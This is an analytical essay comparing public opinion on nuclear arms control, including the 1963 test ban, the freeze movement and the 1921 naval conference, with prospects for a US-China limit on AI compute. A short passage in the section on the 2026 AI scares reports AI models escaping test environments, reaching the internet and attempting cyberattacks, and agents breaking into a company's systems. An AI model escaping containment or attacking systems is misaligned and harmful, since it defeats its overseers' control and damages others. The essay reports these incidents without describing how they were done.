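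The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963). It is unclear how many of those votes the summer campaign won, because officials were already predicting between 80 and 83 on 29 July, a week before the signing, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Test Ban Treaty*. The campaign may have mattered more by keeping senators from withdrawing their support. When the Foreign Relations Committee backed the treaty 16 to 1, Time magazine reported that several of the 16 reserved the right to change their minds. Kennedy's promise of the military safeguards also helped hold the coalition together.

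Public support for the test ban treaty was broad but not deep. In a survey cited in Terchek's *Public Opinion and the Test Ban Treaty* (1970), only about 13 percent opposed the treaty, but 22 percent of men and 47 percent of women had no opinion or had never heard of it. Once the tests moved underground, many people stopped worrying, a change that historian Paul Boyer traces in *From Activism to Apathy*. The arms race continued, with less public pressure to stop it.

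### The freeze movement

By the early 1980s Americans were frightened again. *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement* reports that Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst, drafted a call in 1979 for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. This "freeze" avoided Stevenson's mistake because it would bind both countries. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and voters approved the freeze in most of the states that held referendums that year. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate voted one down.

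The freeze campaign had attention and a simple remedy, but President Ronald Reagan opposed it. He said the Soviet Union was ahead and a freeze would preserve its lead, much as Chinese officials now object to a pause that would leave China in second place. In spring 1982 the White House set up an interdepartmental group to counter the movement's influence on public opinion. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to develop defences against incoming missiles. He was offering frightened people protection without an agreement with Moscow. The movement faded, and Reagan won re-election in 1984, carrying 49 states.

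Historians disagree about what the protests achieved. In *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Wittner sees the first signs of influence in early 1981, when West European leaders pressed Reagan's officials to resume talks on medium-range missiles. This is good evidence that protest helped start negotiations, but the pressure came through Europe, before the American freeze campaign peaked. White House officials took the American movement seriously enough to campaign against the freeze. Reagan went ahead with new missiles in Europe in late 1983, and a treaty to remove them came only in 1987, under a new Soviet leader. The protests probably influenced Reagan's tone and readiness to talk more than the terms he would accept.

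### The 1983 war scare

Reagan's own fear of nuclear war may also have influenced him. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which commanders practised the steps leading up to nuclear war. Some Soviet officials apparently feared that it was cover for a real attack. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2013), a research group in Washington, show Reagan considering signs of Soviet alarm. In January 1984 he gave a noticeably more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union.

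The timing suggests a link, but there are other explanations. Reagan had wanted better relations since 1981, and an election was approaching. Scholars still dispute whether the exercise brought the world close to war. American intelligence did not settle the matter at the time, and an official review in 1990 harshly criticized its performance, according to The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*.

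Most Americans knew nothing of the scare, so it could not have created public pressure. If it influenced policy, it did so through a handful of officials, and they had no agreement ready to sign because Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks that same month.

### Sputnik and the fear of falling behind

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, Americans realised that Soviet rockets might soon carry warheads to their cities. The danger was real, but most politicians concluded that the country needed better rockets. Within a year the government had founded NASA and a new military research agency. Democrats accused Eisenhower of allowing a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour, and Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. America was actually ahead, but Kennedy expanded the missile force anyway.

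Support for halting nuclear tests in Gallup's polls fell from 64 percent in April 1957 to 28 percent in April 1958. The second question left out other countries, which alone could explain the drop, so we cannot tell from these polls whether Sputnik reduced support. Diplomacy continued after Sputnik, and Eisenhower moved toward a test ban that same spring.

People who fear a weapon may want both sides to have less of it, but those who fear a rival's lead will want more of it for their own side. The Cuban missile crisis frightened Americans in both ways, but Kennedy and Khrushchev had both faced the prospect of the same war and wanted to avoid it. The two countries had no such shared fear after Sputnik, which alarmed Americans but was a triumph for the Soviet Union.

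### The AI scares of 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 got attention. In April Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because of what it could do to computer security, and in May Trump and Xi agreed to discuss AI. In July the company Hugging Face reported that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems, and OpenAI admitted that its models were involved. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes several cases of unreleased models escaping the closed environments where companies test them, reaching the internet and attempting cyberattacks.

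Salib's article links these incidents to the statements AI executives made afterward. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that humanity could lose control of AI. He called for slower development, independent oversight of how companies build models, industry-wide regulation, and international agreement on rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed.

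Trump refused the next day. Speaking to reporters at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*), he said America was ahead and should stay there. He blamed the warnings on "negative forces" and said they concerned things that would not happen (MPR News, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He added that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). Some of his allies called the executives' concerns self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

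The sequence stopped soon after the danger drew attention, because there was no agreement on what the danger was. The executives fear losing control of their own systems, while Trump fears losing to China. Bessent worries mostly about terrorists and criminals, and Beijing worries mostly about being held back. Each fear suggests a different remedy, and only the executives' fear is clearly a reason for both countries to slow down.

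The executives also cannot sign a treaty, as Kennedy could. Amodei's requests might lead to a limit on compute, but none of them is itself a limit. MIRI has drafted a treaty, but neither government has put it forward. It would also be much harder to accept than the American draft of 1962, because it would send inspectors into data centres, while the American draft left out the tests that needed foreign inspectors.

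Party politics could make it even harder to agree on the danger. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *特朗普拒绝AI巨头放缓呼吁 称保持美国领先地位* (2026), relayed a Washington Post report that Democrats were using Trump's refusal to slow AI development against him in the midterm campaign. Barack Obama had privately urged the party's leaders to make AI regulation central to their agenda. When Stevenson made nuclear testing a campaign issue in 1956, opinion split along party lines and stayed split for about six months after the vote. Opinion on AI may follow party lines less closely, because the same report said that some Republicans and technology allies were also uneasy about Trump's position.

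The scares did affect diplomacy. Concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Two days before the summit, Campbell wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (2026) that a sweeping slowdown was unlikely but that the two leaders might cooperate on the worst dangers. The leaders set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents but agreed to no limits. The new channel might even relieve some of the pressure for further measures, as the partial test ban did.

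Trump could still come to accept limits. Kennedy signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere about a year after the United States was conducting them under his orders. Garekar thinks major safety legislation or global cooperation is unlikely before a serious incident, but even a serious incident would not necessarily lead to limits. If an American company's model escaped and did great damage in both the United States and China, Trump and Xi might come to fear the same thing. If the model were Chinese, many in Washington would probably respond by competing harder, as they did after Sputnik. Bessent's remarks about Chinese models already suggest this reaction.

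## What the public will support, and on what conditions

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but there is much less evidence in the 2026 polls about whether they would accept a limit that also bound China. In the 1950s, about 65 percent supported ending hydrogen bomb tests if the rival state also had to stop, compared with 15 percent without that condition.

### How worried Americans are

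Between 24 and 28 September 2026, the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64 percent called it "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans chose "too fast".

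In the same month, a Quinnipiac University poll of adults nationwide found that 38 percent were very concerned, and another 35 percent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Politico got a similar result from more than 2,000 adults, 63 percent of whom saw "a real possibility" that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 2026). The fear crosses party lines here too. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 60 percent of Trump voters and 70 percent of Kamala Harris voters saw at least a moderate chance of that happening.

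People can believe AI is likely to drive humanity extinct without basing their vote on it. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, 27 percent held this belief, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found that a quarter of all voters expected extinction but left AI off that list. They made up more than nine in ten of those who expected it. A senator who voted against a limit in mid-2026 would therefore have had little to fear from these voters, though the warnings and incidents since June may have raised AI's importance.

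Americans are also more concerned about humans using AI to do harm than about autonomous AI agents, by 52 to 33 percent in a Quinnipiac poll. Their view is closer to Bessent's concern about terrorists and criminals than to the AI executives' fear of losing control. A government could address their concern with shared safeguards against misuse, without capping compute.

### Slowing down alone

Quinnipiac asked people which of four things AI companies in the United States should do. Forty-seven percent wanted them to slow down, and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. A full stop was more popular in Politico's poll, where 48 percent agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing its development outright. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) was closer to Quinnipiac's result, reporting that Americans wanted to slow AI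 but not stop it.

Politico's 48 percent is far above the 15 to 28 percent who wanted America to stop its hydrogen bomb tests alone. One reason may be that slower AI doesn't feel like much of a sacrifice. Fifty-three percent of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34 percent expected more good than harm. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, so he would have reason to like a pause whatever China did.

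In a Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent said AI companies should meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Many of them may regard the slowdown as a benefit, so the question does not measure what they would give up for safety. A question that mentions a rival state would be a better test.

Respondents to a Politico poll were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down on AI and potentially fall behind in order to reduce the risk, and Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep America's lead. But when Change Research, a polling firm, put a similar choice to 2,702 registered voters in April, a majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if that might mean ceding the lead to China, according to Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were less enthusiastic than others, but more of them favoured regulation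 than opposed it.

The two results may differ partly because people hear protection in "stricter rules" and defeat in "fall behind". Politico also polled all adults and did so five months later, which probably explains some of the difference. Neither pollster offered an option in which nobody falls behind.

Voters would rather not choose between stricter AI rules and a lead over China. In an earlier Change Research survey, from March 2025, majorities wanted stricter rules at home and also wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's development of AI. Hawks and supporters of limits can therefore each accurately cite part of the survey.

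When people have to rank these goals, they usually put leading in AI second. About eight in ten of AP-NORC's respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, found that 43 percent considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. The figure was 54 percent among Republicans and 34 percent among Democrats. It was 56 percent among people aged 65 and over and 26 percent among those under 30.

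Pew also asked which country was ahead. Thirty-six percent said China and 12 percent said the United States, while 18 percent thought the two were level and a third were unsure. This is the opposite of what Bessent says, and it could hurt a proposal for a mutual limit. People who think China is ahead may object that a limit would preserve its lead, as Reagan argued that the nuclear freeze would preserve a Soviet one. But they also have no American lead to protect. Nobody seems to have asked which consideration matters more to them.

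### Terms forced on China

The poll that found the highest support for a deal with China is not a sound basis for predicting support for a mutual limit. Between 8 and 10 May 2026, the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) for ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI safeguards, asked 750 Republican voters about an agreement on AI. It found that 77 percent supported one (47 percent strongly and 30 percent somewhat) and only 9 percent were opposed.

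The survey question, put only to Republicans, was about Trump sitting down with China to "force them to agree to American rules on artificial intelligence". The rules would stop terrorists from using AI to launch cyberattacks or build biological weapons, keep AI from ever controlling nuclear weapons, and make sure that "America, not China, sets the global standard". Republican voters would probably like every item on this list, and the United States gives up nothing. Someone who wanted to beat China could say yes as easily as someone who wanted to slow AI down. Trump's name would also have raised support among Republicans.

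Other answers in the same poll are better evidence of support for a limit. Seventy-one percent of these Republicans wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems. Eighty-one percent said the government should be able to delay a new system's release if national security experts found that it posed a serious cyber or biological threat. They accepted restrictions on American companies, which a mutual limit would also require, but they did so for the sake of American security and without making China's consent a condition.

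### A treaty that binds everyone

The closest thing to a poll on a mutual limit concerns weapons. In July and August 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults about a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and fire on targets without a human decision. Under the treaty, member states would have to disclose how their weapons use AI and let a United Nations agency inspect them. States outside the treaty would come under pressure to adopt the ban. The program's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains the full text.

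The researchers first briefed people and showed them arguments for and against the treaty. One argument against it was that countries or terrorists who refused to sign, or who signed and cheated, would gain an advantage over those who complied, and that AI weapons would be more accurate and keep soldiers safer. Sixty percent found this argument convincing, including 65 percent of Republicans. Even so, 74 percent ended up favouring American work towards the treaty, with almost no difference between the parties.

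This is encouraging for a compute limit because people heard the standard objection about cheating, took it seriously and mostly supported the treaty anyway. They also accepted international inspection of American weapons, which are at least as sensitive as data centres. But the question did not name China or ask whether America should sign if China refused. And the ban would cover the military use of AI that people like least, whereas a limit on training would also restrict uses they value. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about six military uses of AI, and fully autonomous lethal force had the lowest support in every country.

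Support for the weapons treaty has fallen seven points from 81 percent in March 2024, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The drop is probably too large to be sampling error. Support for most of the domestic rules in the same survey barely changed over that period, so Americans may have become warier of binding their own military in particular.

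| Kind of question | What the pollster asked about | Sample | In favour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One side slows | American companies slowing down or stopping | Adults, September 2026 | 77% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| One side slows, or unclear | Pausing AI development outright | Over 2,000 adults, September 2026 | 48% | Landymore |
| One side slows, rival may gain | Slowing down and potentially falling behind | Over 2,000 adults, September 2026 | Split | Goddard |
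| One side slows, rival may gain | Stricter rules, even if China takes the lead | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Majority | Swartz |
| All sides accept limits | A treaty against autonomous weapons, with inspection | 1,202 adults, summer 2025 | 74% | Program for Public Consultation |
| One side imposes terms | Making China accept American rules | 750 Republican voters, May 2026 | 77% | ARI |

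None of these questions is about a mutual slowdown of AI itself. Most people who would support the United States slowing down alone would probably also support slowing down with China. But some who want strict American laws may not want a treaty that depends on China keeping its word or lets Chinese inspectors into American buildings, so the figures for slowing alone may not be a minimum for a mutual slowdown.

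### Safety first, international rules a distant second

A conjoint experiment can show which parts of a proposal people like, while a poll cannot because it covers one package at a time. Researchers show people pairs of proposals whose features vary at random, ask them to choose one from each pair, and compare how often proposals with a given feature are chosen.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies wrote the rules, and whether the rules applied nationally or internationally.

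Safety made the most difference. Across the seven countries, people chose a safety proposal about 56 percent of the time and an innovation proposal about 44 percent, a gap of 12 percentage points. They also slightly preferred governments to companies and international rules to national ones, but those gaps were only about a quarter as large.

The preference for international rules did not appear in the United States or China, the two countries that matter most to a compute limit. Americans showed no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are thinking of their country's competitive position, as other researchers have found with trade and the environment.

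This seems inconsistent with the test-ban polls, in which Americans much preferred a ban that bound everyone. But the experiment described regulation at "the international level" and did not assure respondents that a named rival would have to comply. An American could easily picture a distant agency telling the United States what to do. Supporters of a limit might therefore do better to promise that China will be bound too than to praise international governance. Across the whole sample, the preference for international rules was also stronger for AI used in war than for AI used in workplaces or policing, so people may be more willing to accept shared rules when they think of AI as a weapon.

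People in the experiment with high incomes, high education and managerial or professional jobs put less weight on safety than everyone else did. The officials and executives who would negotiate a limit or lobby against it mostly come from this group, so they may value safety less than the public does.

### How much reciprocity matters

The state that moves first risks looking foolish if the other side does nothing. Researchers measured that risk in April and May 2023 through survey experiments in the United States and China about the trade war between them. They asked 1,913 Americans and 1,601 Chinese to imagine that one country had removed tariffs on $100 billion of the other's goods. The second country then removed tariffs on $150 billion, $100 billion or $50 billion of goods in return, or did nothing. Respondents said whether they approved of how their own country had handled the situation.

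| The second country's reply | Americans, when the US moved first | Americans, when the US replied | Chinese, when China moved first | Chinese, when China replied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | 77% | 67% | 76% | 79% |
| $100 billion | 79% | 72% | 76% | 77% |
| $50 billion | 63% | 69% | 67% | 84% |
| Nothing | 60% | 45% | 63% | 70% |

Among Americans, approval was 72 percent when the United States matched a Chinese concession and 45 percent when it did nothing, a difference of 27 points. In China, matching raised approval by 13 points when the United States was the country replying. When China replied, the difference was only 7 points, which could be due to chance.

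Even when their country moved first and the rival gave nothing back, 60 percent of Americans and 63 percent of Chinese approved of their country's handling, which is more than one might expect. People in the country that moved first were about as unhappy with a half-sized reply of $50 billion as with nothing, although people in the country that replied were content to give that little. Each public tends to view its own modest step more favorably than the same step by its rival.

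A government can defend a compute limit more easily at home if its rival visibly makes a matching cut. But a match is hard to define when one country has several times as many chips as the other. Equal numbers and equal percentages would produce very different cuts, and each government would have a reason to present the version that made its own side look generous.

Tariffs are an easier case than AI. If China ignores a tariff cut, the president can quickly restore the tariff and lose little. If the United States paused AI training and China did not, it might be unable to make up the lost months. The researchers also told all respondents that the trade war was costly to both sides, whereas many people think the AI race is worth winning. Approval of an unanswered pause would probably be lower than 60 percent.

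Public support also depends on who the partner is. Schweinberger and Sattler (2023) asked Americans, Australians and Germans about tariff cuts with various trading partners. Respondents were generally willing to reciprocate an ally's concession, but less willing to reciprocate one from an adversary such as China or Russia. So rivalry weakens people's wish to reciprocate, but the 27-point gap shows that some of that wish remains.

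### Cost, participants and enforcement

Researchers have tested treaty design most directly on climate change. *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2013) reports a conjoint experiment in France, Germany, Britain and the United States that varied an agreement's cost, how countries would share it, how many would take part, and any penalty for missing targets. Support rose when costs were lower, more countries joined, the division of costs followed a familiar idea of fairness, and violators faced a small penalty. Responses were similar in all four countries.

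AI pollsters have neglected cost more than any other feature. None of the questions described here includes a price for slowing down. Yet a strict cap would lower the value of the big technology companies' shares, and therefore of many people's pensions. If the climate results also apply to AI, opponents of a limit could reduce support for it just by citing a cost.

The climate researchers found that people were more supportive of an agreement when it included more countries and when it covered a larger share of world emissions. A limit on compute agreed between the United States and China would include only two countries. But unlike any two-country climate deal, it would cover most of the problem from the first day, because the two countries hold most of the relevant hardware.

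The public appears to support enforcement, and more so when there is a treaty to enforce. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2014) reports that people surveyed in the United States and 25 other countries would support imposing economic sanctions on polluters and publicly shaming them, especially if the polluters were violating a treaty. If people think the same way about AI, a government that catches its rival training a forbidden model will find it easier to retaliate when voters see the training as a broken promise.

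Tingley and Tomz also found that few people thought their country should cut fossil fuel use only if others did the same. This counts somewhat against the argument about reciprocity.

The difference from nuclear testing is probably best explained by what happens if the other side carries on. Cutting American carbon emissions helps a little even if China keeps emitting, whereas an American halt to nuclear tests might have left the Soviet Union with better bombs. AI resembles climate change to people who worry about jobs or about an American company losing control of its own model, since slowing at home helps with both, but it resembles nuclear testing to people who worry about Chinese power. A promise that China will also stop should matter mainly to people worried about Chinese power, and the Politico poll suggests that they are more often Trump voters.

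People also care whether a deal is balanced. Brutger and Rathbun (2021) described to Americans a hypothetical trade agreement in which the United States and an unnamed partner each cut tariffs by 30, 60 or 90 percent. Respondents supported balanced deals as much as deals that favoured the United States, though they thought the balanced ones fairer. Support was lowest when the United States gave up more than it got. If the same holds for AI, a president would need to show only that the United States isn't giving up more than it gets, and wouldn't have to promise that China will submit to American rules.

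### Whether warnings change minds

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's 2019 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a test of whether arguments about an AI arms race could change American opinion. All participants read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. The first urged heavy American investment to stay ahead. The second quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning, but with an appeal from Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of all people.

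Zhang and Dafoe then asked whether people agreed that America should spend more on military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this made the race worse. They also asked whether people agreed that America should work hard to cooperate with China, even if America had to give up some of its advantages.

On average, people weakly agreed with both military investment and cooperation. Their answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, so many people did not see the policies as alternatives. Only the Musk article had a clear effect. Zhang and Dafoe estimate that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, and its readers were more likely to see a conflict between racing and cooperating. The Hawking article carried the same warning but had little effect, so it is hard to tell whether the warning or something else about the Musk article changed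 people's answers. The result also predates ChatGPT.

People who fear AI do not always favour restraint. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people who thought AI risky had a stronger preference for safety over innovation. Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw AI as risky to be more sceptical of military AI, but found them somewhat more supportive of it. These people may think their own army needs a dangerous technology because other armies will have it. The finding is only a correlation, but it resembles the American reaction to Sputnik.

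Knowledge of AI seems to be more consistently linked to caution. Lundgren and Tallberg found more support for regulation among people who knew more about AI. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, Americans who scored high on a knowledge test were more likely to see the risks of expert-level and superhuman AI as good reasons not to develop it. But people who already worry about AI may read more about it, so educating the public would not necessarily make people more cautious.

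### Chinese opinion

Chinese citizens support regulating AI at least as much as people in the other six countries Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed. On a seven-point scale, the Chinese sample averaged 5.59, the highest of the seven, compared with 5.40 in the United States. Chinese respondents also had the strongest preference for rules written by governments instead of companies.

Respondents were much less clear about what the rules should be for. Those in China and India had the weakest preference for safety over innovation. In China the preference was small enough that it could be chance, although it became statistically significant when Lundgren and Tallberg left out the weights that adjust the sample to the population. Lundgren and Tallberg think people in countries at an earlier stage of development may put more value on growth driven by technology. If so, it would be harder for Beijing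 to present a freeze as a benefit.

All these figures warrant caution. Chinese respondents rated every proposal in the conjoint experiment higher than respondents elsewhere did. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute this to different habits in answering surveys, so they rely more on the questions that forced people to choose. The comparison of 5.59 with 5.40 comes from a rating scale, so it may mean nothing. The researchers also recruited respondents through online panels, which miss people who are not online. In addition, 31 percent of the Chinese sample and 43 percent of the American sample failed an attention check.

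A harder problem is that people may not feel free to criticise the state. In the trade-war experiments, respondents rated "their country" rather than their leader or government, a choice made because of the political environment in China. Even so, Chinese approval never fell below 63 percent, whatever China did, while American approval ranged from 45 to 79 percent. Chinese respondents may have been more satisfied, or some may have hesitated to say their country had made a mistake. Comparing approval between two versions of a scenario is safer than relying on the overall levels, because a general habit of approving raises approval in both versions. But if many people approve of everything, the comparison will understate how much they care about the difference between the versions.

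Results from other places cannot fill the gap either. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of surveys that mainly covers the United States and Britain, cautions against generalising its findings to other parts of the world.

Chinese opinion is a weaker constraint than American opinion. Xi does not need two-thirds of an elected senate to approve an agreement, and state media can prepare the public for a change of policy. But years of official talk about a technological struggle with the United States could make an agreement look like surrender, and Chinese leaders pay attention to nationalist anger. The trade-war survey results suggest they have room to compromise. When the United States made the first concession, between 77 and 84 percent of Chinese respondents approved of a Chinese concession in return, whatever its size.

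### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested either public's support for a mutual cut in AI compute or a shared ceiling on training runs. The evidence is about support for AI rules that bind no particular rival, a weapons treaty, and deals on carbon and tariffs.

A simple version would copy the surveys of 1955 and 1956. Pollsters would ask whether the United States should cap the computing power used to train AI, then ask those who said no whether they would accept the cap if China adopted it too. The number who changed their answer would show how much public support an American president would gain from China's agreement. A conjoint version could vary the cost to households, the division of cuts between the two countries, the presence of Chinese inspectors in American data centres and the penalty for cheating. The survey should explain what a training run is,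 since few people have any reason to know.

There is a similar gap among specialists. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying AI experts in the United States and China about which risks are real and which methods would deal with them. According to the paper, the answers would probably be contradictory, with no clear majority, but they might also show that experts on the two sides agree on more than they realise. Finding such agreement could help negotiators, because the September summit ended without a shared definition of a security threat.

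## Dividing the cost between a leader and a follower

Even if Washington and Beijing both wanted a limit on AI computing power, they would still have to agree on how much each gives up, and one of them owns far more chips than the other.

### Four versions of equality

In a hypothetical case, the leader has 10 million H100-equivalents and the follower has 2 million, a gap of 8 million and a ratio of five to one. Four simple rules would have the following effects.

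| Rule | Leader destroys | Follower destroys | What they keep | Remaining gap | Remaining ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at today's levels | 0 | 0 | 10 million and 2 million | 8 million | 5:1 |
| Each cuts 50 percent | 5 million | 1 million | 5 million and 1 million | 4 million | 5:1 |
| Fixed ratio of 2:1 | 6 million | 0 | 4 million and 2 million | 2 million | 2:1 |
| Equal ceiling of 2 million | 8 million | 0 | 2 million each | 0 | 1:1 |

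The leader would favour the freeze, which lets it keep all its chips and its whole advantage. If it had to cut, it would want equal percentages, and it could point out that it was scrapping five chips for every one the follower scrapped. The follower would answer that it still faced a rival five times its size. It would prefer the equal ceiling, under which the leader does all the scrapping and loses its lead. Both can fairly claim to want equality, since equal percentages cut both stockpiles by the same share and an equal ceiling sets the same limit for both states. If each side instead scrapped the same number of chips, say 1 million, the leader's advantage would grow from five to one to nine to one.

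States sometimes agree to destroy more weapons than their rivals do. The Soviet Union did so in 1987, when it and the United States both agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles, of which the Soviet Union had more.

Whether a fixed ratio is a compromise depends on the number, because 5:1 would preserve the leader's whole advantage and 1:1 would eliminate it. In the table, the leader scraps 6 million chips to reach 2:1, but it could instead keep all 10 million while the follower built up to 5 million. Neither side would lose hardware, but the world total would rise from 12 million chips to 15 million, a poor result for anyone who wants a limit because they fear AI. Plan A takes roughly the second route, with the ratio of American to Chinese compute falling from 10:1 to 1.75:1 while the total keeps growing.

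The follower also has to decide whether it cares more about the gap in chips or the ratio. Suppose the agreement collapses and each state uses all its chips for a forbidden training run of 10^28 FLOP, with the same daily work per chip as in the calculation for 16 H100s. The leader, with 10 million chips, finishes in about 12 days, and the follower, with 2 million, takes about 59. If both had first halved their stocks, they would take about 23 and 117 days. The cut halves the gap in chips, from 8 million to 4 million, but doubles the leader's head start, from 47 days to 94. Both sides would have longer to notice the violation and react, but a follower that expected the deal to fail might still be better off without the cut.

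A limit on training runs avoids some of this arithmetic. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues sets the same training ceilings for everyone but leaves the number of chips unequal. In the invented case, the leader could still serve five times as many users with existing models, but it could no longer use its extra chips to train a better model, which is the advantage the follower fears most.

### Hughes offers up his own fleet

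In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan had to settle the same question about capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers by which people then measured a navy. All three were building more. Japan's "eight-eight" plan called for eight battleships and eight armoured cruisers, none more than eight years old, according to *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022).

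Japan's navy minister, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, doubted that his country could afford to compete with the United States. In February 1919 he told a parliamentary budget committee that Japan was "simply not up to it", according to Sadao Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). Yet when the Americans invited Japan to a conference, part of the Japanese press was appalled, because Washington wanted to discuss policy in East Asia as well as ships. Militarist papers called the invitation "the greatest calamity that has ever overtaken the Japanese Empire", according to Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922).

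The conference opened in Washington on 12 November 1921. Earlier peace conferences had ended with resolutions that governments should study disarmament, and Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes told the delegates that the time for such resolutions had passed. He proposed that no country build a capital ship for at least ten years, then read out which ships each navy should scrap.

Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921) proposed naval cuts, starting with the United States. It would break up all 15 capital ships it was building, on which it had already spent more than $330 million, along with many of its older battleships. Britain would stop work on four new ships and dispose of 19 old ones. Japan would drop its plans for eight ships and scrap ten old ones, along with seven that it had recently launched, was building or had gathered material for. Hughes said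 no naval power should have to make such sacrifices alone.

He had also chosen to measure each navy by the tonnage of its capital ships, with credit for unfinished ships according to how much of the work was done. This suited the United States, which had the most half-built ships. Anyone capping compute would also have to decide how to count chips on order and half-finished data centres.

The proposal produced fleets in a ratio of about 5:5:3. The final treaty limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each (FCDO, 1924).

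### What 60 percent meant to Japan

Japanese naval planners wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage and were getting 60. According to Oh (2025), in *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936*, they assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be at least 50 percent larger than the defending one. If Japan had 70 percent of America's tonnage, the American fleet would be 43 percent larger, and Japan should be safe. At 60 percent, it would be 67 percent larger. By the treaty's figures, the dispute was over 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size allowed.

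Kato Tomosaburo led the Japanese delegation. The American proposal left him "dumbfounded", but he decided at once that Japan had to accept it. He thought American bases in the western Pacific mattered more than the fleet ratio. He accepted 60 percent on condition that the United States, Britain and Japan stop fortifying their island possessions there, so the United States could no longer strengthen its bases in the Philippines and Guam. Roger Dingman, a historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, explains that an American fleet without forward bases would arrive weaker, which improved Japan's odds in a battle near home. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had proposed to scrap.

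Japan still made major concessions. It gave up its alliance with Britain and abandoned 14 unfinished or planned ships, which left it with ten capital ships to America's 18, according to Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*.

Japan accepted the limits partly to save money. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* quotes the Japanese delegates as wanting "to escape the burden of defense that stifles our industry". Oh puts more weight on status. Japan was the first non-white great power, and in 1919 the Western powers had rejected its proposal to write racial equality into the League of Nations covenant. Japanese leaders were willing to give up ships because they hoped that cooperating in Washington would confirm their place among the leading nations. The delegates also reported that the Americans had been surprisingly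 friendly to them and that Hughes had respected Japan's position as far as he could.

### How generous was the offer?

Hughes's offer led to a provisional agreement among the main delegates on 15 December, about a month after his speech, and they signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. By naming American ships first, he made it hard to say that the United States wanted only its rivals to disarm. His plan was instantly popular, and it surprised the admirals, who had no time to organise against it.

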